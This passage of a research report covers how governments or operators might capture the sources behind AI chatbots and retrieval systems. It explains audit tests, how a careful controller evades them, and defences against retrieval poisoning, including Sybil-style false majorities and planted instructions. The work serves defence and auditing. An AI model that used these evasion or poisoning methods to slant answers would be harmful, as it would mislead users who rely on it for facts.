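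A controller can avoid detection by lying rarely and letting its outlets differ on things it doesn't care about. Many lies are harder to hide, because each one adds another mistake that the outlets share.

The method can also fail if the controller's outlets are in the majority. The program may then accept the official falsehood as the right answer, and the outlets will appear to agree only because they are all correct. Copying is also harder to detect on questions with few possible answers. With two possible wrong answers instead of ten, a shared mistake raises the odds of copying only about eightfold. Copying doesn't prove capture, since the bookshops copied one another without anybody telling them to.

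Waight and colleagues searched an open dataset for copied text. Outsiders can't do this with commercial training data, but they could look for shared mistakes in chatbots' answers. If five chatbots give the same wrong date for a minor event, and that date appears on only one website, the chatbots probably depend on that website directly or indirectly. The mistake needs to be arbitrary, because models also make the same errors on questions that are difficult for all of them.

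### Comparing versions over time

A page can look reasonable today and still be captured, so an auditor may learn more from how it has changed. The auditor saves dated copies of the page and makes two lists, one of outside events that should affect it, such as new studies or court judgments, and one of orders and changes of management. It's best to make both lists before looking at the edits, because an auditor who has already seen a change can nearly always find some event that seems to explain it.

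| | The page changed | The page stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| The facts changed | Probably an ordinary update | Neglect or capture |
| The facts did not change | Suspicious, especially soon after an order | No evidence either way |

An auditor can use the same method on a retrieval index, but should also save the top results for a fixed list of questions, because the ranking can change even when the documents don't.

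Auditors should keep their own copies of a site's pages, because the site's log can be unreliable, as Grokipedia's was. A regulator's files can also serve as the earlier version, as they did for the antidepressant trials.

Timing alone can mislead an auditor. The health agency that changed its painkiller page under a new minister, for example, might just have finished a review that began a year earlier. The auditor should check whether the page cites new evidence and whether pages on unrelated subjects changed at the same rate. An internal email would show why the page changed, but outsiders seldom get one.

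This test misses an evidence base that was already captured when the first copy was saved. It can also miss gradual changes. A controller can change "unsafe" to "possibly unsafe" in spring and then to "under review" in autumn, and each edit will look minor. A website can also block archiving software, although an auditor can record when the blocking began.

### Changing one detail of the question

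In a substitution test, the auditor asks a system nearly the same question twice, changing only something that should not affect the right answer. In 2024, Forethought proposed that independent evaluators publish such comparisons. They would compare similar questions, only one of which touches on a political subject or the developer's business, and check whether the AI becomes more evasive, changes its tone or relies on very different sources.

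Researchers have since run several versions of this test. Liu and colleagues changed the country named in political requests and found that Chinese-developed models refused more often when that country was China. Waight and colleagues changed the language of the question, Li and colleagues changed the documents, and Schuster and colleagues changed the name of the source above a table.

An auditor could give a chatbot the university's results for Varnholt and ask whether the water is safe, then ask again, attributing the same numbers to an invented town abroad. If the chatbot warns people in the invented town but reassures people in Varnholt, the measurements can't explain the difference.

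One pair of answers shows little, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Suppose the auditor asks 200 pairs of questions and the two answers disagree in 30 of them. If the disagreements were random, about 15 would favour the official position. If 25 or more do, chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce such a result only about once in 6,000 audits.

Swapping the documents can also show where the problem is. If the answer changes when the auditor replaces the ministry's index with an independent one, the problem was in the index. If the answer stays the same, the official position may come from the model's training or instructions, or the independent documents may happen to agree with the ministry.

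The hardest part is finding a change that should not affect the answer. Real countries differ in more than their names, so a chatbot that describes two countries' elections differently may just be accurate. Invented places avoid this problem, but a model may treat them as fiction and answer more freely.

The test also misses a position that doesn't depend on the detail the auditor changed. For example, comparing DeepSeek-R1's answers in Chinese and English would have understated its slant, because the model favoured the Chinese government in both languages. A developer who knew the auditor's questions could also train a model to answer both questions in each pair the same way, perhaps by giving the official answer to both.

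### What a careful controller can still hide

A controller who knows these tests can evade most of them. It can report honestly whatever foreigners can measure, allow its outlets to disagree about sport, take control before anyone starts saving copies, and keep its position the same in every language. The autocracies in Martinez's study already seem to report their trade figures honestly. So a system that passes all four tests may still depend on a captured evidence base.

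Some facts are hard to hide because people experience them directly. In Martinez's example, Venezuelans could see the economic crisis whatever the government reported. But a resident of Varnholt can't taste lead at the levels found in the water, and nobody can personally observe how many people die in a country's prisons in a year.

Omissions on such subjects are the hardest to detect. Forethought suggests testing whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing it with an AI. The test could expose a misleading omission even if everything the AI told them was true, but researchers would need to know the right answers.

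Auditors can sometimes tell that a document is missing, though not what it contained. A monthly report may stop after ten years, or a surviving paper may cite one that has disappeared.

A controller can avoid leaving even that trace by making sure nobody collects the information. The Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the findings were unsatisfactory. Officials who remember such a case may never begin an unwelcome count, or may produce an acceptable number from the start. If the university had never tested the 60 homes in Varnholt, there would be no study to delete and no earlier version to compare. A chatbot would then report no known problem near the smelter whether or not the water was safe.

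## Which safeguards hold when some of the evidence is captured?

Because a careful controller can avoid detection, developers need safeguards that work even when nobody knows which sources are captured. Most of these safeguards compare sources with one another, so they fail if the controller holds too many of the sources.

### How many captured sources can a majority tolerate?

Suppose nine sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. Now suppose a controller captures some of the nine and has them all give the same false answer:

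| Captured sources | Honest sources that must be right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 98% |
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 94% |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 85% |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 66% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 33% |
| 5 | 5 of 4, which is impossible | 0% |

With four of the nine sources captured, the honest ones still outnumber them, but the majority is wrong two times out of three because every honest mistake adds a vote for the official position. Picking one of the nine at random would do better, giving the right answer 44% of the time. If each honest source were right 95% of the time, the majority would be right 77% of the time.

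The calculation also depends on the nine sources having separate origins. If all nine reprint the same news agency, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the controller has to capture only the agency. Copy detection can sometimes reveal such copying. Using sources with opposed interests doesn't guarantee accuracy. Pooling rival governments' media made chatbots' answers more consistent but moved them further from Wikipedia's.

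### Answering from each document separately

An ordinary grounded system gives the model all the retrieved documents at once, so a single bad one can spoil the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which they describe as the first defence with a mathematical guarantee against this. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for grounding.)

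RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. If the question is which mountain is highest, the model might answer "Mount Everest" from nine documents and "Mount Fuji" from a tenth that an attacker planted. In one version, a program extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in at least two of the ten answers. It drops "Fuji", and the model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the documents again.

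One bad document can affect only the keywords close to the cut-off, so a program can check every possible result. If even the worst one gives the right answer, the question counts as certified. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

Xiang and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B, a small model, on 100 questions about current events. With clean documents, RobustRAG got 71% right and an undefended system 69%. When they planted a false document, RobustRAG still got 72% right, while the undefended system fell to 16%. But a controller may find a stronger attack than the ones they tried. Allowing for that, they could certify correct answers to only 38% of the questions when one document in ten was bad.

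The certified share falls as the number of bad documents rises, and reaches zero when five of the ten are bad. Xiang and colleagues explain that the useful honest documents have to outnumber the bad ones. If three of the ten documents are bad and only three of the seven honest ones address the question, the guarantee fails.

RobustRAG also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long to answer, depending on the task and version. Quality fell most for long answers, because a list of keywords loses detail. On biographies, the keyword version reduced Mistral's quality score from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100.

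### Newer defences

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep more of that detail. It also gets a separate answer from each document, but uses another model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are all consistent and gives their full text to the answering model. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

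With GPT-4o-mini and clean documents, this system answered 76% of the current-events questions correctly, compared with 77% for an undefended system and 71% for RobustRAG. After an attacker corrupted the top-ranked document, this system scored 70%, the undefended system 49% and RobustRAG 68%. The biographies scored 80.1 with clean documents, almost as high as without any defence. The attack in these tests was a planted instruction telling the model what to answer, but Shen and colleagues report similar results with planted falsehoods.

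*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of documents instead of single ones. It represents each group as a list of numbers, finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups, and uses the group at its centre. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly on one test and gave the attacker's answer to 1%.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a second model as a detector in *RAGSentinel*. They measure how each document changes that model's internal state just before it answers, subtract the change common to all the documents, and discard the documents that differ most from the rest. They report low attack success rates even against attackers who know the method.

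The guarantees differ in what they promise:

| Defence | What it guarantees | Bad documents allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | A minimum quality for the answer to a particular question | Fewer than the useful honest ones |
| Shen and colleagues | Probably no bad document reaches the model | Up to a fifth |
| Tan and colleagues | A limit on how far bad documents can shift the combined text's numbers | One in eight, with groups of three |
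| Quan and colleagues | No bad document reaches the model, if bad ones look different enough to the detector | Fewer than half |

The limit of one bad document in eight follows from a condition in the paper by Tan and colleagues that more than half of the groups must be free of bad documents. Eight documents form 56 groups of three. One bad document leaves 35 clean groups, but two leave only 20, which is less than half.

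The guarantee from Shen and colleagues also depends on the model that checks for contradictions. When eight of ten documents are honest, their theorem holds only if the model wrongly flags fewer than one in 16 pairs of honest answers as contradictory. The model they used gets about one in 11 items wrong on a standard test. That test is not quite the same task, but the guarantee may well not apply to a system that retrieves only ten documents.

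### What if the controller holds the majority?

All four defences are meant to stop an outsider who can plant a few documents. Xiang and colleagues trust the search engine and think an attacker is unlikely to compromise all the top-ranked sites. Tan and colleagues think poisoning a large share of the documents would cost too much. Neither assumption is safe when a government can dictate what newspapers print or give orders to the company that runs the index.

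The defences also differ in whether they rely on search ranking. Shen and colleagues rely on it because search companies have spent decades making it hard to manipulate, but they exclude attacks on the search company's own systems. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rankings or dates, because an attacker can manipulate both. Their approach makes more sense when whoever controls the evidence also sets the ranking.

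If most of the retrieved documents follow the official position, these defences can protect it. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents about Varnholt's water, and eight repeat the ministry's claim that every home is safe. The university study and the newspaper article are the outliers. Quan and colleagues' system keeps at most five of the ten, so it could easily discard both. Quan and colleagues argue that an attacker can't reword a false claim to erase the trace it leaves in the detector. But the system measures distance from the majority, and a true claim can also be far from it.

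None of the four can restore a document that the controller removed before the search. They work only if the results still include enough honest documents by people independent of the controller.

### One author with many voices

A controller can create a false majority by writing several documents itself. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested whether it matters how different those documents look. ("Sybil" is the security term for one party that pretends to be many.) For each of 500 questions, they gave a model six passages supporting the same false answer, two supporting the right one, and two others. The six false passages were either nearly identical or worded differently.

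| The model's answer | Six near-identical passages | Six differently worded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| The planted falsehood | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Declined to answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The model repeated the falsehood almost six times as often when the wording varied, perhaps because the passages then looked like independent reports. But it was right less than a fifth of the time either way, compared with about 47% on a larger set of questions with ordinary search results. So a controller who only wants to keep people from the truth can do it by repeating the same text.

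Filters for duplicate text are much better at catching copies. One that compared words caught all the near-identical groups and none of the reworded ones. Another that compared meanings caught 98.6% of the reworded groups at its most sensitive setting, but it also flagged 12.1% of honest pairs of passages on the same topic. An operator who removed those passages would lose independent evidence.

It would be safer to give each owner one vote, however many documents they publish. The operator then has to know who owns each source, and a controller will try to hide its ownership behind websites that seem unrelated.

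### Paying reporters for agreement

An organisation that pays people to check claims may be unable to tell who did the work properly. It can pay each checker for agreeing with the others, a method called peer scoring. If the checkers all investigate honestly and independently, they are most likely to agree on the truth.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that reporters can also agree without doing the work, by all using an easy-to-read shared signal, such as the text label on a picture, instead of examining the picture. Peer scoring alone can't rule this out as long as such a signal exists.

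In Varnholt, the ministry's press release is the signal reporters can copy without effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporters earn 10 points for agreeing with a colleague, and that careful work takes effort worth 1 point and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Two careful reporters agree 82% of the time, so each averages 7.2 points after effort. Two reporters who repeat the press release always agree and earn 10. If the release is false and the others repeat it, a lone careful reporter agrees with them only 10% of the time and averages zero points after effort, so reporters have a reason to repeat the release even if the ministry bribes nobody.

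Occasional checks against the truth can fix this. The organisation could send a random share p of the reports for an independent laboratory test, pay S points for each of these that matches the result, and pay a flat fee for the rest. If the press release is right on a share r of the questions, careful work pays off when

p × S × (0.9 − r) > 1

If S is 10 and r is 0.5, the organisation has to check more than a quarter of the reports. If it raises S to 100, it has to check more than one in 40. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that simple spot checks like these needed less access to the truth than a large class of schemes that combined checks with peer scoring.

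A mostly truthful controller is also a problem under this formula, because when r reaches 0.9, copying the press release is as accurate as careful work and no reward makes the effort worthwhile. The organisation should therefore concentrate its checks on the subjects where the ministry has most reason to lie. If r is 0 on those subjects and S is 10, checking just over 11% of the reports is enough.

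Peer scoring needs reporters who form their views separately. Spot checks need a result that neither the reporters nor the controller can set, and the reporters must not know which answers the organisation will check.

### Removing text that the law has slanted

A developer can also remove captured material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model that covers 34 European languages.

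Tilde's main argument is that Russian law makes Russian-language web text a poor guide to public opinion on some subjects. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and the country has also restricted public expression about LGBT rights. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so on these subjects it is likely to give the state's view, whatever people privately think. A model that treats the text as a fair sample of opinion would wrongly take the lack of public dissent as agreement with the state.

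Tilde first removed websites on lists of disinformation and other unwanted sources, including outlets banned under EU law, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. A program then sorted this text into 200 topics by which words tended to appear together, and Tilde deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

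Nobody knows how much the filter changed the model's answers. Tilde did not test for political bias, and cost kept it from training a second model without the filter. It warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. A cheaper test would be to train two small models, one with the 5% and one without, and ask both about the war in Russian and in other languages.

One objection to filtering the data is that whoever does it becomes a controller. Outsiders can check Tilde's reason for filtering, since anyone can read the Russian laws. But its method removed whole topics, so it would have deleted an exiled journalist's article against the war along with an official one supporting it. Tilde admits that the filtering may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forum discussions.

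Tilde also applied the topic filter only to Russian, reasoning that people writing in its other languages can express a range of views on these subjects. That is doubtful for Turkish, one of those languages. To avoid becoming a controller of the evidence itself, a developer could apply the same legal test to every language, publish the list of deleted topics, and keep work by dissenting writers whose independence it can establish.

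A developer who filters out a state's text by topic also assumes that the remaining text is independent of that state. The Pravda network publishes in many languages, so a translated story on an unlisted website could pass through Tilde's filters.

### Labels that show who controls a source

A developer can keep official sources available and tell readers who controls them. A chatbot could mark a citation as "state-owned" or "published by the ministry responsible for the smelter". Readers could then decide how much weight to give the ministry's figures.

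The chatbot probably shouldn't write these labels itself, since Claude made mistakes doing this in Siskind's tests. But whoever keeps the list also has influence, and labels can change, as Voice of America's did in 2025. So the list needs dates, published criteria and an editor with no stake in the outlets.

A label on a website can also miss copied text, such as the official Chinese wording that had spread to company and fiction sites.

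In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a 2026 paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues call for technical provenance systems, which could help by recording where information came from. They expect AI agents to rely increasingly on other agents. If one agent summarises a ministry's page and another cites only the summary, the reader won't see that the claim came from the ministry unless the record stays attached to it. Marchal and colleagues also expect agents to reorganise archives and so influence which knowledge remains accessible. A useful record would therefore also have to include what an agent moved or removed.

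Even an accurate label only gives readers a reason for doubt. They can't learn from it what is true or that the university study is missing.

### Trust that sustains itself

Even if better safeguards exist, trust lock-in may keep people using a captured tool. Forethought points out that such a tool's answers can promote it and disparage its rivals, for example when users ask whether to switch. Lock-in can also start without a controller, when a mediocre tool is the first one available.

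Forethought is most worried about this in tools that track misinformation, because a widely trusted judge of what is true has enormous influence. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. As AI automates the work, computing power will matter more, and anybody with enough money can buy that. Such tools would then be closer to what Alexander calls a symmetric weapon, one that is equally available to good and bad actors.

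The proposed remedy is to make the tools open and auditable, so that when people disagree about which tool deserves trust, outsiders can inspect how each one works and measure how it behaves. Forethought expects this to discourage misleading tools too, since their makers would be more likely to get caught. It suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money publish evaluations, which could cost less than building rival tools.

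Forethought also argues against waiting, because if people who worry about misplaced trust stay out of the market, someone else will still get the advantage of being first.

An audit of a tool that answers from documents has to cover the document index as well as the code, because the operator could delete reports from the index without changing any code. Outside auditors would also need dated copies of the index, the ranking rules and a record of removals. Several auditors are better than one only if they don't depend on the same government, funder or developer.

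Someone also has to be able to act on the audit's findings, since a public edit history alone did not end the capture of Croatian Wikipedia. Users of a captured tool need an alternative with a separate set of documents, and they need to hear about the audit from a source other than the tool.
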